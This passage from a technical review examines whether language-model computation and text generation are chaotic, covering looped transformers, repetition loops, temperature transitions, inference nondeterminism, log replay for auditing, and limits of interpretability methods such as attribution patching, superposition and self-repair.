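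Researchers can look for this reasoning in small tasks whose intermediate steps are known. *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) trained models to follow arrows between 16 nodes. The prompt lists the arrows in random order, and the model must predict where a walk of a given length ends. The training data doesn't label the nodes along the way. A model that looped a four-layer block eight times learned the task in all five training runs. An ordinary 32-layer model with eight times the parameters failed in all five runs at the same learning rate, but succeeded in four out of five at a lower one.

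Sesodia and colleagues then trained linear classifiers to read each intermediate node from the hidden state. In most runs of the looped model, the nodes became readable in order over the course of the loops. In the successful ordinary model, nearly all of them became readable near the end, in layers 25 to 32. Models with 16 loops took about one step per loop in two of three runs and finished early, while models with four loops took several steps per loop.

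To test whether the model used these states, Sesodia and colleagues gave it two prompts with the same arrows but different starting nodes, and copied the state near the answer from one prompt into the other. In two of three training runs, copying after the second loop or later always made the model finish the walk from the first prompt and give that prompt's answer. In the third, this happened only after the sixth loop. This is strong evidence that the copied state contained what the model needed to finish the walk.

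The description fits some trained models better than others. Reading the state with the model's own output layer showed the full sequence in only one training run for each number of loops. In one accurate model with 16 loops, most intermediate nodes never became readable. Copying in a state from a prompt with different arrows should have made the model begin the walk under one set of arrows and continue it under the other, but this happened in only one run out of five. Even for this simple task, a researcher would have to check each trained model separately.

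In *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers*, Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues (2026) trace which training examples influenced each loop. Every loop uses the same weights, so the gradient with respect to those weights is a sum of one term per loop. A standard score for a training example's influence therefore splits exactly into one part per loop. They report using these scores to recover the circuits of small finite-state machines in models trained on parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. A machine with two states can do this by switching state at every 1. The scores show how training shaped a computation, but they are not a test of whether changing the model's internal state changes its answer.

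They also applied the method to a looped language model with 330 million parameters, where influence grew geometrically from one pass through the loop to the next. They suggest that the model had learned to represent its own progress through the loop. A loop that settles could produce the same pattern without representing its progress. As in a recurrent network, the term for each pass contains the Jacobians of all later passes. If the loop damps changes, the terms for earlier passes shrink more, so later passes have more influence.

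Evidence for readable reasoning in larger models is mixed. According to Sesodia and colleagues, Lu and colleagues (2025) decoded Huginn's hidden states using its own output layers and found only limited evidence of a chain of steps. Sesodia and colleagues suggest that trained classifiers might reveal more, since classifiers worked better in their own models. Huginn's training also used a varying number of loops, and ordinary text has no correct intermediate answer for every loop.

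Blayney and colleagues trained classifiers on Huginn's states to predict the final answers to school science questions, rather than the steps in between. Accuracy rose over roughly the first ten loops and then levelled off, so the early loops were adding useful information. Across the models they studied, later loops did not make the predicted next token meaningfully more certain. The loop in the Attractor Models may do little reasoning, since removing it after training hardly changes the predictions.

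## Is text generation by a language model chaotic?

Text generation is sensitive to small changes, but nobody has shown that small differences grow exponentially from token to token. When researchers run a model twice from almost the same prompt, the two texts usually stay identical for a while and then diverge at a single token. At low temperatures, the text can also settle into a loop, which is ordered behaviour.

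Each step of generation takes the whole context, meaning the prompt and everything generated so far, and adds one token. The last layer gives every token y in the vocabulary a score z_y, called a logit, and the sampler picks y with probability

e^(z_y/T) / Σ e^(z/T)

where the sum runs over the vocabulary and T is the temperature. A low T strongly favours the highest logit. In the limit T = 0, called greedy decoding, the model always takes the token with the highest logit, so the context determines the whole continuation.

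Strictly, greedy decoding cannot be chaotic if the model reads only a fixed number of recent tokens. The number of possible contexts is finite, so one must eventually recur, and the text repeats from there. But with 150,000 possible tokens and a window of 1,000, the number of contexts has more than 5,000 digits, so this guarantee has no practical effect. It is more useful to measure how fast small differences grow over the length of a real text.

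### Paired runs of a reasoning model

Under greedy decoding, a small disturbance leaves the text unchanged until it swaps two nearly tied tokens.

Jaca and colleagues looked for this effect in the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model whose layers they had measured. They used prompts that asked for long answers, such as a technical review of propulsion systems for interstellar travel, and ran each prompt several times with slightly different disturbances. They tracked the cosine distance between the last-layer states of two runs, using a sliding window of 16 tokens.

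In about 90% of pairs, the two runs began with identical tokens. Over this stretch, only the hidden states differed, and the distance between them could shrink, so the exponent was negative. Once the runs picked different tokens, the distance rose quickly and then levelled off. This pattern explains the poor exponential fits. The team instead used the number of tokens before the first difference, which varied widely from pair to pair.

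The distance between the texts rose more gradually when measured sentence by sentence, using a separate model that turns each sentence into a vector. This is weak evidence of steady growth, because measuring whole sentences also makes a sudden jump look more gradual.

Only attention can carry the disturbance from the prompt to later tokens. Jaca and colleagues tested attention's role by letting each token attend only to a limited number of recent tokens.

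| Size of the attention window | When the two texts diverged |
|---|---|
| One token (each token sees only itself) | Never |
| Very small | Almost at once |
| Intermediate | Never, within the length generated |
| Large | Consistently, but after a delay |

With a very small window, the disturbed tokens make up most of what the model reads. With an intermediate window, the larger context dilutes the disturbance at first. Once identical new tokens fill the window, the disturbed prompt has dropped out and the two computations are the same from then on. With a large window, the prompt remains and can still change a later token choice. These runs used a disturbance of 0.0001. Elsewhere the paper uses 0.00025 to 0.0005, partly to avoid rounding error, so rounding may have affected the exact window sizes at which the behaviour changed.

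### Steady growth or a threshold?

Jaca and colleagues interpret these results, together with their recurrence plots and correlation dimensions, as signs of chaos. They argue that nearby paths in chaotic systems can also stay close for a long time, then separate quickly when they reach a region that strongly stretches differences. They acknowledge that discrete tokens prevent a reliable estimate of the largest Lyapunov exponent, and that they followed generated text in only one model.

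A threshold would produce the same pattern without any growth from step to step. Until the first different token, the two contexts differ only by the change the experimenters made to the prompt, and that change stays the same size. At each new token, it could reverse the order of two nearly tied logits.

The two explanations predict different waiting times. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of tokens have a gap of less than 1 between their two highest logits, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the disturbance shifts this gap by 0.01 in a random direction at each step. The top two tokens swap only if the gap is below 0.01 and the shift is in the right direction, so the chance of a swap is 0.1 × 0.01 × ½, or 0.0005 per token. The average wait is then 2,000 tokens, and a disturbance ten times smaller raises it to 20,000. In a chaotic system with an exponent of +0.05 per token, a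 disturbance ten times smaller delays separation by only ln(10)/0.05, or about 46 tokens.

Jaca and colleagues did not vary the size of the disturbance enough to distinguish these cases. Repeating the runs in higher precision, with disturbances spanning several powers of ten, could distinguish them.

Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, provide some support for the threshold explanation within a single step. They moved the prompt's vectors by tiny amounts in Llama 3.1 8B and in GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model. Most moves left the final state exactly unchanged, and a few made it jump. The jumps hardly affected the choice of token. The top logit led the next highest by 0.5 to 1.0 on average, and in three of the four tests its smallest lead matched the average to four decimal places.

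The choice of next token became sensitive to tiny changes only when the top two logits were almost equal. Islam and colleagues found such a state close to the prompt "The capital of France is" and moved it over a grid of points no more than a hundred-millionth away in each direction. About 16% of neighbouring points gave different top tokens. They call this chaotic, but they studied a single pass through the network and did not measure how a difference grows from one token to the next.

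Farid writes that nobody has measured the Lyapunov exponent of text generation, and lists measuring it as an open problem. We can therefore accurately call ordinary text generation sensitive, but the claim that it is chaotic is still a hypothesis.

### Feeding back an average instead of a token

A model can avoid the threshold by never choosing a token. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* studies a loop that feeds back the average of all the tokens' input vectors, weighted by their probabilities. Jones fixed the prompt and left one slot after it for this average, so that each step computes

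x → Σ p_y(x) · e_y

where x is the vector in the slot, e_y is the input vector of token y, and p_y(x) is the probability the model gives that token. In the smallest model, x has 896 numbers. The state does not grow, and in most of the models tested the map is smooth, so the loop has well-defined exponents and cycles.

The Jacobian of this loop is a product of three factors:

(1/T) × (covariance of the token vectors) × (Jacobian of the network)

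The covariance is large when several tokens with different vectors share the probability. For two tokens whose vectors are one unit apart, it is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the first. If their logits differ by 1, then p(1 − p)/T is about 0.0005 at T = 0.1, 0.20 at T = 1 and 0.025 at T = 10. At low temperatures one token has nearly all the probability, and at high temperatures the factor 1/T damps every change. Small changes are therefore most likely to grow at intermediate temperatures. In four long sweeps of the temperature, Jones found chaos only between about 0.6 and 1.9.

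Jones tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Changing the temperature alone produced chaos in 11 of the 14 models swept on regular grids. Steering, which adds a constant vector to the residual stream, widened the chaotic range. In the region studied most closely, 30% of the combinations of temperature and steering strength counted as chaotic, and 74% of a random sample of these remained chaotic for 100,000 steps. The outcome also depended on the starting vector. At one combination of temperature and steering strength, the loop was chaotic from one starting vector, with an exponent of +0.095 per step, but repeated "is it" indefinitely from another, with an exponent of −1.29.

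In this loop, small differences grow at the rate the exponent predicts. Jones ran 192 chaotic loops twice, changing only which other computations the hardware processed alongside them, so that the two runs differed by rounding error. In 190 cases, the runs came to differ by more than 1%, typically at about the step the exponent predicted. In 182 of 192 repeating loops, the two runs stayed within 1% of each other for all 1,500 steps.

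Jones stresses that ordinary generation is a different system from the averaged loop. As the temperature falls towards zero, the averaged loop becomes greedy decoding with a one-token memory, which must end in a cycle. Jones also found that whether the loop was chaotic revealed little about ordinary answers. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was 7.1 percentage points less accurate on multiplication problems for which the loop was chaotic, but the gap vanished once Jones controlled for problem difficulty.

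### Repetition loops

Small models that decode greedily often repeat a phrase until they reach the length limit. Farid had GPT-2 and the 160-million-parameter Pythia model continue 40 prompts for 320 tokens each. For each model, 37 of the 40 continuations ended in a loop, and the median loop in GPT-2 was 23 tokens long.

Such a loop is an attractor only of the recent tokens, because the full context keeps growing. Each pass adds another copy of the phrase to the context, which makes the next repetition more likely. For each cycle, Farid measured the smallest gap between the logit of the repeated token and the highest logit among the other tokens. In GPT-2, the median of this gap rose from 0.36 in the second cycle to 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth.

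The gap determines how hard the loop is to leave. If there is only one exit, meaning one rival token at one step of the cycle, the chance of taking it is

1 / (1 + e^(gap/T))

which is close to e^(−gap/T) when the gap is several times T. Chemists know this as the Arrhenius law, in which the gap is the energy barrier to a reaction. With a gap of 0.36 and a temperature of 0.5, the chance of escape is about one in three per cycle. With a gap of 3.63, it is about 0.0007 at temperature 0.5, so an escape takes about 1,400 cycles on average. At temperature 0.9 it is about 0.018, or one escape in 56 cycles. Real loops are easier to leave than this, because every step of the cycle has rivals.

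Farid checked the law against the stored logits of real loops. At low temperatures, the logarithm of the escape probability fell linearly with 1/T, and the slope was typically within about 7% of the measured gap. This agreement is unsurprising because the law follows from the formula the sampler uses. The more informative result is that the gap grew between the second and sixth cycles in all 36 GPT-2 loops that Farid compared and in 35 of 37 Pythia loops.

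The gap also stops growing, typically at about 4.2 in GPT-2. Sampling at any temperature above zero will therefore eventually break a loop, though the text may end first. When Farid sampled 200-token continuations from GPT-2, 68% ended in a loop at temperature 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and none at 0.9 or above. In Pythia models, the final gap rose with model size, from 3.0 at 70 million parameters to 4.8 at a billion.

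Text can stay repetitive after a model leaves a loop. In one test, Farid's program went back to the start of each loop and sampled again from there. Exact loops disappeared at temperature 0.5, but 91% of the texts were still repetitive. On maths problems at temperature 0.2, the small reasoning model Qwen3-0.6B never looped exactly, but it kept returning to the same step in slightly different words, and 13 of 18 attempts reached the length limit.

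### Between repetition and nonsense

As the sampling temperature rises, loops become rarer and the text eventually becomes incoherent. Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima describe this as a phase transition, like the loss of magnetism in a heated magnet, in *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024). Their early experiments used GPT-2. In the June 2026 version, they generated texts with Pythia-160M, labelled each word with its part of speech, and measured how strongly the labels at two positions were correlated.

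At temperature 0.4, the correlation levelled off above zero however far apart the words were. At 1.6, it fell quickly towards zero. Near 1, it fell slowly, following a power law, as it does in human writing. Nakaishi and colleagues found similar behaviour in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and in models of five other languages. They conclude that natural language itself lies near a critical point between repetition and incoherence.

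Power laws have other possible causes, however. In *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, Kühn and Rosenow (2026) built artificial languages from branching rules, loosely like the way topics branch into subtopics and then words. They could calculate the exact probability of each next token, so they needed no trained model. Correlations followed a power law at every temperature they tested, with no sign of a transition. A power law near temperature 1 is therefore weak evidence of a critical point. But correlations in the artificial languages did not level off at low temperatures, so these languages don't explain the repetitive phase in the trained models.

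The number of transitions is also unclear. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the effect of temperature depends strongly on the prompt. In one case it finds changes at temperatures near 0.02 and 0.5, and suggests that "crossover" is a better word for the second. The same kind of change appeared in a simple model that draws words by their overall frequency and ignores how they combine.

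None of these results shows that generation is at the edge of chaos. Above the transition, the text is disordered because the sampler draws tokens increasingly at random, whereas chaos is irregular behaviour that can arise without randomness.

### Repeated paraphrasing

Generated text can also settle down when each step is a whole paraphrase. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers had models paraphrase English and Chinese sentences, then repeatedly paraphrase the results. The texts tended towards a cycle of two, in which each paraphrase resembled the one from two rounds earlier. The study measures this with a score of 1 minus the average distance between paraphrases two rounds apart, so perfect alternation scores 1. According to Farid, the cycles form even when the model samples at random.

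Each round starts from only the latest paraphrase, so the process can return to an earlier state, which token-by-token generation cannot do because its context keeps growing. A model could therefore be sensitive to tiny changes within each paraphrase and still produce an orderly sequence of paraphrases.

### Different answers at temperature zero

The same prompt sent twice at temperature zero may produce two different answers, because computers round the results of arithmetic, and so the order of additions can slightly change a sum. With 64-bit floating-point numbers, for example, (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 gives 1, but 10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 1) gives 0, because adding 1 to −10²⁰ has no effect after rounding.

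In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced most of these differences to changes in batch size, the number of users' prompts a server processes together. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, and it affects how the hardware splits up long sums and therefore how it rounds them. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the lab adds that the problem is not unique to graphics chips.

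The lab fixes this by rewriting the operations so that their results do not depend on the batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building these operations into SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. Jones points out that other small differences, such as those between two graphics chips, can still make chaotic loops diverge.

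How much this matters depends on the task and on how the model generates its answer. Jones gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model 256 school maths problems in batches of 16 and then 8. With ordinary greedy decoding and written reasoning, 2.3% of the final answers changed. With a published method that feeds back averages, 21% changed, but 17.6% still changed when the same procedure fed back only the most likely token, so averaging was probably not the main cause. The procedure answered at most 30% of the problems correctly, compared with 89% for ordinary decoding.

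In three reasoning models that sampled their tokens, changing the batch size changed between 10% and 22% of the answers. However, the answer never changed in the 477 cases where the model finished both runs within its length limit. The wording of a model's output can therefore be sensitive to small changes without making the final answer unreliable, at least on problems with a single correct answer.

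### Checking a recorded run

An auditor might check a log of a model's output by running the same prompt again. If the new text differs, the log may still be accurate, because a rounding difference early on could have changed which of two nearly tied tokens the model chose. If the original run used random sampling, the auditor would also need the random draws to reproduce it.

A better check is to feed the recorded tokens back into the model and recompute the logits at each step. The context then always comes from the log, so a rounding difference at one step cannot change the text used at the next. Jones tested a similar precaution on the loop that feeds back averages. When both runs received the same recorded averages, the share of answers that changed with the batch size fell from 21% to 6%.

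If the original run was greedy, every recorded token should have the highest logit or very nearly the highest. A token with a much lower logit suggests a different model, different settings or an altered log. The replay also recovers the internal states, apart from rounding, so the auditor can examine how the model processed the recorded text. The run could most easily have produced a different token where the gap between the two highest logits is smallest.

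A replay cannot show what the model would have done with a different prompt. To find out whether one sentence in the prompt led to a harmful action, the auditor has to remove the sentence and generate new text. The wording will probably change whether or not the sentence mattered, so a single new run proves little. The auditor needs to compare how often the action occurs in many runs with the sentence and many without it.

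## Does chaos make a network harder to interpret?

Chaos makes it harder to predict a network's exact output over a long run. But most of the known difficulties in interpreting trained language models have other causes, and stability makes some of them worse. An auditor who replays a recorded run uses the network itself to check each step, but understanding the network requires a much smaller description. Such a description leaves things out, and those omissions could matter if the network amplifies small errors.

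### Why chaos might be an obstacle

Suppose a description of a network adds an error of 1% of the state's size at each step. If the largest exponent is −0.1 per step, old errors fade as new ones arrive, and the total never exceeds about 10.5%. If the exponent is +0.1, the errors can add up to the size of the state itself within about 24 steps. Making the description a hundred times more accurate only delays this to about 70 steps.

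Chaos also limits other research tools. A Jacobian is accurate only near one state, and in a chaotic network nearby trajectories soon leave that neighbourhood. Small interventions can have large effects, so a researcher who changes one component slightly and sees a completely different output may have found an important component, or may have set off a divergence that any change would have caused. Two generated texts can likewise diverge after a single different token. Random recurrent networks acquire exponentially many fixed points once they become chaotic, so a list of those points no longer summarises the dynamics.

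AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews the evidence for chaos in brains and concludes that nobody could completely predict or control a brain. It adds that some human behaviour is still predictable, and that one can in principle steer a chaotic system by correcting it before small differences grow large. Chaos in a brain may amplify molecular noise that nobody can measure, but someone inspecting a neural network can read every number in its state and repeat the run exactly, apart from rounding differences.

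### Computational irreducibility

A stronger claim is that some systems have no shortcut description. An astronomer can calculate where the Earth will be in a thousand years without following it day by day. A process is computationally irreducible if the only way to learn its result is to carry out every step. The physicist Stephen Wolfram connects this idea to machine learning in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* Training keeps whatever works, whether or not a person could understand it. Wolfram argues that forcing the result to be understandable would prevent training from using irreducible processes, and so make it much less successful.

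Some writers on AI safety and policy conclude that studying a model's circuits will not show what it will do any faster than running it, and that laws requiring complete explanations will fail. They accept that coarse descriptions can still work. The gas laws, for example, relate pressure to temperature without tracking individual molecules, but they can be used to answer only a few questions.

Irreducibility is a different property from chaos. The logistic map at r = 4 is chaotic, yet it has an exact shortcut. If the starting value is sin²θ, one step gives 4 sin²θ cos²θ, which equals sin²(2θ). After n steps the value is therefore

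xₙ = sin²(2ⁿθ)

This formula gives step 1,000 directly, although the calculation requires knowing the starting value to about 300 decimal places. By contrast, a digital computer's circuits pull every voltage back to the level that stands for 0 or 1, so small electrical disturbances die out, yet no general method can work out what an arbitrary program will do without, in effect, running it.

Wolfram's argument is general and does not show that any particular trained network is irreducible. The sentiment classifiers described earlier had a fairly good shortcut, since a word-scoring model with a few temporary adjustments recovered most of the accuracy that the recurrent network gained from word order. Irreducibility also matters less for a single answer, because running the model once takes little compute. It would matter more to someone who wants to know what a model will do on the countless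 inputs that nobody has tried.

### The cost of finding a circuit

Even if a short description exists, finding it may take too much computation. *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* proves that basic questions about circuits in standard kinds of networks are infeasible to answer, even approximately. Such results usually assume that certain well-known problems have no fast solution. They also usually concern the worst case, so they do not rule out finding a particular circuit in a particular model.

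Researchers can find circuits with less computation if they accept a weaker standard. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied a standard that requires only that a circuit works and contains at least one component it cannot do without. Hadad and colleagues explain that a binary search can find such a circuit with a number of tests that grows with the logarithm of the network's size, or about 20 tests for a million components. Trying to remove each component once takes a million tests, and repeating this until no single remaining component can be removed without breaking the circuit can take up to about a trillion.

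The standard that takes less computation can give a poor description. In the six-component toy network mentioned at the start, one component is enough, but a circuit of five components also meets this standard. Even a single test can take a lot of computation if it has to show that the circuit matches the network over a whole region of inputs.

These difficulties arise because the number of possible circuits doubles with each added component. This happens even in a network that damps every disturbance, so none of the difficulties depends on a Lyapunov exponent.

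### A simple chaotic system and an opaque ordered one

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz's model of convection is a standard example of chaos, and it consists of three short equations:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)
dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y
dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The Lorenz system's largest Lyapunov exponent is about 0.9 per unit of time, so an error of one millionth grows to about size one in roughly 15 time units. But its equations describe it completely and can be used to predict the effects of interventions. For instance, if someone changes the parameter ρ from 28 to 10, a short calculation shows that the system now has two stable fixed points, at x = y = ±4.9 and z = 9, and almost every trajectory settles at one of them. Jaca and colleagues found that recurrence plots of a language model resemble those of the Lorenz system. The resemblance is in how the states move, and does not suggest that the model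 has a comparably short description.

A huge lookup table, by contrast, can be ordered but hard to interpret. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a machine that stored a separate answer for every ten-token prompt would need about 10⁴⁷ entries. If it always selected the stored prompt closest to the signal it received, a slight disturbance would not change its answer, so it would be perfectly ordered. But if the answers followed no pattern, no description of the machine would be shorter than the table. Real models have far too few weights to store such a table, so they must exploit regularities, but an inspector can't identify those regularities from stability alone.

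### Superposition

Superposition makes a network harder to interpret even when its dynamics are stable. Researchers generally assume that a network represents each feature, such as "this text is in French", as a direction in its activity. A state of d numbers has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but networks seem to represent more than d features by letting the directions overlap.

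For example, a state of two numbers can hold three features along the directions A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). If only B is active, measuring the state along each direction gives 1 for B and −0.5 for A and C, so B is easy to identify. If all three are equally active, they cancel to (0, 0), the same state as when none are active. The arrangement works only if few features are active at once.

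Superposition works better in larger states. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. If 100 features are active at full strength, their overlaps with an inactive feature typically add up to about 0.16, which a network can distinguish from a real signal of 1. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) argues that superposition still loses information in practice because noise makes similar features hard to separate. It therefore predicts that models will make more mistakes when combining features at small angles to each other.

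Damping does not separate the features. If the two-number state above halves at every step, all disturbances fade, but the state still mixes A, B and C. Researchers try to separate the features with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are separate networks that rebuild a state from a long list of candidate features, using only a few at a time. SAEs often find directions that make sense to people. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) describes this as the main evidence for superposition, though indirect. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) adds that several mechanisms could operate in a layer with fewer dimensions than features, so counting dimensions does not show how the layer computes.

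### Do gradients predict the effects of interventions?

To find out whether a component matters, researchers often use activation patching. They run a model on two similar prompts, replace the component's activity in one run with its activity in the other, and let the later layers recompute. The component's effect is the resulting change in the output, such as the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. Every component needs a separate run, so researchers often use attribution patching instead, which estimates all the effects from one gradient:

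estimated effect = gradient · (new activity − old activity)

The estimates come from a linearisation, so comparing them with the real effects shows how far a local linear description holds in a trained model. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reported an early comparison, in which the match was fairly weak. The estimates accounted for 27% of the variation in the real effects and were on average about twice as large as those effects.

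Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, made the comparison for models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. Their three main tasks were identifying which of two named people the next word should refer to, choosing a number larger than the one given in the prompt, and recalling a fact. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of real effects.

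| Model and task | Gradient alone | With one curvature correction | With five smaller corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, numbers | 7.4 | 0.6 | – |
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 |

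The error depended heavily on the task, and larger models did not consistently have larger errors. The corrections account for how the gradient changes with the activity. The leading error is ½δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in activity and H is the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian). Zhang and Wang found that this curvature was 2 to 66 times the component's own curvature and almost uncorrelated with it. They conclude that most of the error comes from how the later layers respond.

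Corrections helped on tasks involving names and numbers but hardly helped on tasks involving facts. In principle, adding up the gradients along the whole path from the old activity to the new one gives the exact effect. But on the smaller models' fact tasks, an estimate from ten points along the path had errors of 32% to 64%. This may mean that the effect changes abruptly between those points.

A poor gradient estimate is not evidence of chaos, because it can come from a component that barely responds to small changes. Suppose an attention weight is 0.99 and a swap lowers its pre-softmax score by 7. The gradient predicts that the weight will fall to about 0.92, but it falls to about 0.08. *AtP* (2024) identifies this saturation as one reason gradient estimates miss important components. Another is cancellation. If a component's direct effect and its effect through later layers nearly cancel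 in the gradient, a small error in either produces a large relative error in the total.

The errors are often systematic enough to correct. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in a GPT-2 example, and that a component's errors tended to recur from prompt to prompt. Using measurements of some real effects to correct the other estimates reduced the error in average effects on factual recall by 75% to 79% in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. If the errors had come from erratic divergence on each prompt, measurements on earlier prompts would have helped little with later ones.

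The estimate also depends on where the gradient is measured. If an output changes as x² while x goes from 0 to 1, the gradient at x = 0 predicts no change, but the gradient at x = 0.5 predicts the true change of 1. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that estimates from midpoint gradients came close to the real effects at the point where the model produces its answer. These estimates assume that the output changes fairly smoothly, so they could fail where it jumps.

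Estimates can still fail completely. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) studies models that control robots from images and written instructions. In one of them, the correlation between the estimated and real effects was only 0.09, which was not statistically significant. For most types of change, the estimates were reasonable in the early layers but increasingly too small in the later ones. Amplification over many layers probably did not cause these errors, because it should have made them worst in the early layers, where a change has the most layers left to pass through.

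Jaca and colleagues' finding that a language model responds in proportion to very small changes is consistent with this evidence. Replacing a component's activity is a much larger change, so a linear description of a model can be accurate for very small changes but unreliable for replacements.

### Regions where small changes do little

In 2024, two groups reported that the activity of trained language models has stable regions, or plateaus, within which small changes hardly affect the output. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*, rotated the residual stream vector of GPT-2 small at an early layer while keeping its length constant. When they started from real activity, the output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°, whereas it began to change immediately when they started from a random vector. They also found that the output was more sensitive to changes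 towards other real activity than to changes in random directions, but Heimersheim later lost confidence in that result because of problems with the baseline.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, gradually moved the vector after the first layer from its value for one prompt to its value for another. For prompts with quite different continuations, the output usually stayed almost constant, jumped, then stayed almost constant again. For similar prompts, it changed steadily. Untrained models had no such plateaus, and the jumps became sharper with training and with model size, up to 7 billion parameters. The team saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma.

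These regions can make a model easier to describe. In a 500-million-parameter Qwen model, moving between two dissimilar prompts typically crossed one boundary, while hundreds or thousands of individual gates switched sign. Naming the region a state is in may therefore take far fewer words than listing what every gate does. But a gradient measured inside a region does little to predict the jump at its edge, so a replacement that crosses the edge can have an effect that its gradient failed to predict.

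*Activation plateaus*, a later report from a 2025 research fellowship, found that the plateaus in GPT-2 Large build up gradually as more layers process the vector. Holding the feed-forward blocks' outputs constant removed the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs constant had little effect. The plateaus also remained in a version of the model without layer normalisation. The feed-forward blocks' Jacobians were largest at the plateaus' boundaries, so a network can damp changes in one place and amplify them strongly a short distance away. An exponent averaged over many states would hide this difference.

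Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested whether plateaus help networks handle superposition. In theory, a network that computes with overlapping features needs to suppress interference but not the features themselves, so it should respond more readily to a change along one feature than to an equally large change spread across two. They built candidate features from pairs of prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", then measured how far they had to rotate a state in each direction before a late layer changed substantially.

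They summarised the results with an exponent p. If the network treats a mixture like a single direction, p is 2, and larger values mean that it favours single directions. When two directions are equally sensitive on their own, an even mixture has to be larger by a factor of

√2 · 2^(−1/p)

to leave the plateau. The median p for features built from prompt pairs was 2.3 in Gemma-2-9B, which makes this factor about 1.05. Directions from an SAE and from a search for sensitive directions had medians of about 2.2, while random directions and other controls stayed close to 2. The results for prompt pairs held in six models. They also included plateaus in a Gemma model, so the earlier exception does not seem to apply to the whole family.

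This is good evidence that models treat some directions specially, but an effect of around 5% is modest. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think better estimates of the true features would raise it, because p was between 3 and 3.4 in a toy model whose features they knew. They acknowledge that plateaus could have another cause, such as a general tendency to return unusual states to the range the network normally visits. In preliminary tests, searching for directions with the highest p did not reliably find features. If the error-correction explanation is right, however, superposition helps keep these networks stable and can also make them hard to read.

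### When later layers compensate

Stability can also hide what a component does. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports that removing one attention layer caused another to compensate. It also reports that late feed-forward blocks tend to reduce the score of the most likely token. If a component that had been raising that score is removed, these blocks may reduce it by less, which offsets part of the drop. The models compensated even when trained without dropout, which might have taught them to cope with missing parts.

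*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that models of different sizes and families compensated for the loss of attention heads, though incompletely and to a degree that varied from prompt to prompt. This happened even for some heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, which has no later attention or feed-forward block to compensate. The final normalisation could account for part of this. Suppose a head contributes a vector of length 3 and everything else contributes one of length 4 at right angles to it. The total length is 5, so after normalisation the other components contribute 4/5, or 0.8. Without the head, the total length is 4 and they contribute 1.0, which is 25% more.

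Compensation by later layers makes it harder to interpret experiments that remove part of a network. If a head raises the correct answer's score by 2 and the later layers add back 1.2 when researchers remove it, the score falls by only 0.8. That drop correctly measures how much the model depends on the head, but it underestimates how much the head was contributing. Researchers therefore need to measure how the later layers respond as well as the final output.

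### Do errors build up in a description made of features?

Researchers can also test a feature-based description by substituting it for part of the network. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes an experiment in which Wes Gurnee replaced a model's activity with an SAE's reconstruction. This changed the model's predictions more than a random change of the same size did. Since a few directions dominate the signal passing through many layers (about seven of Llama's 4,096), a small error can matter a lot if it lies along one of them. But Heimersheim and Mendel found that uniformly random directions have unusually little effect on the output, so comparing reconstruction errors with them makes the errors look worse than a fairer baseline would.

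*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) tests the effect of replacing many parts of a network at once. It replaces the feed-forward blocks with transcoders, which imitate them using a limited number of active features. One set of transcoders was trained on the original network's activity. When every transcoder in this set also received that activity as input, the prediction loss rose by as little as 0.18, or about a 20% increase in perplexity if the loss uses natural logarithms. When each transcoder instead received activity that already contained the errors of the earlier ones, the loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5, which multiplies perplexity by about 18 to 33.

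Errors accumulated across the layers, but this does not prove that the original network amplifies them. The transcoders were not trained on inputs with such errors and may have handled them badly. Replacing only one layer with a transcoder raised the loss by only about 0.13 to 0.19 in the best case, so the original layers tolerated one transcoder's errors fairly well.

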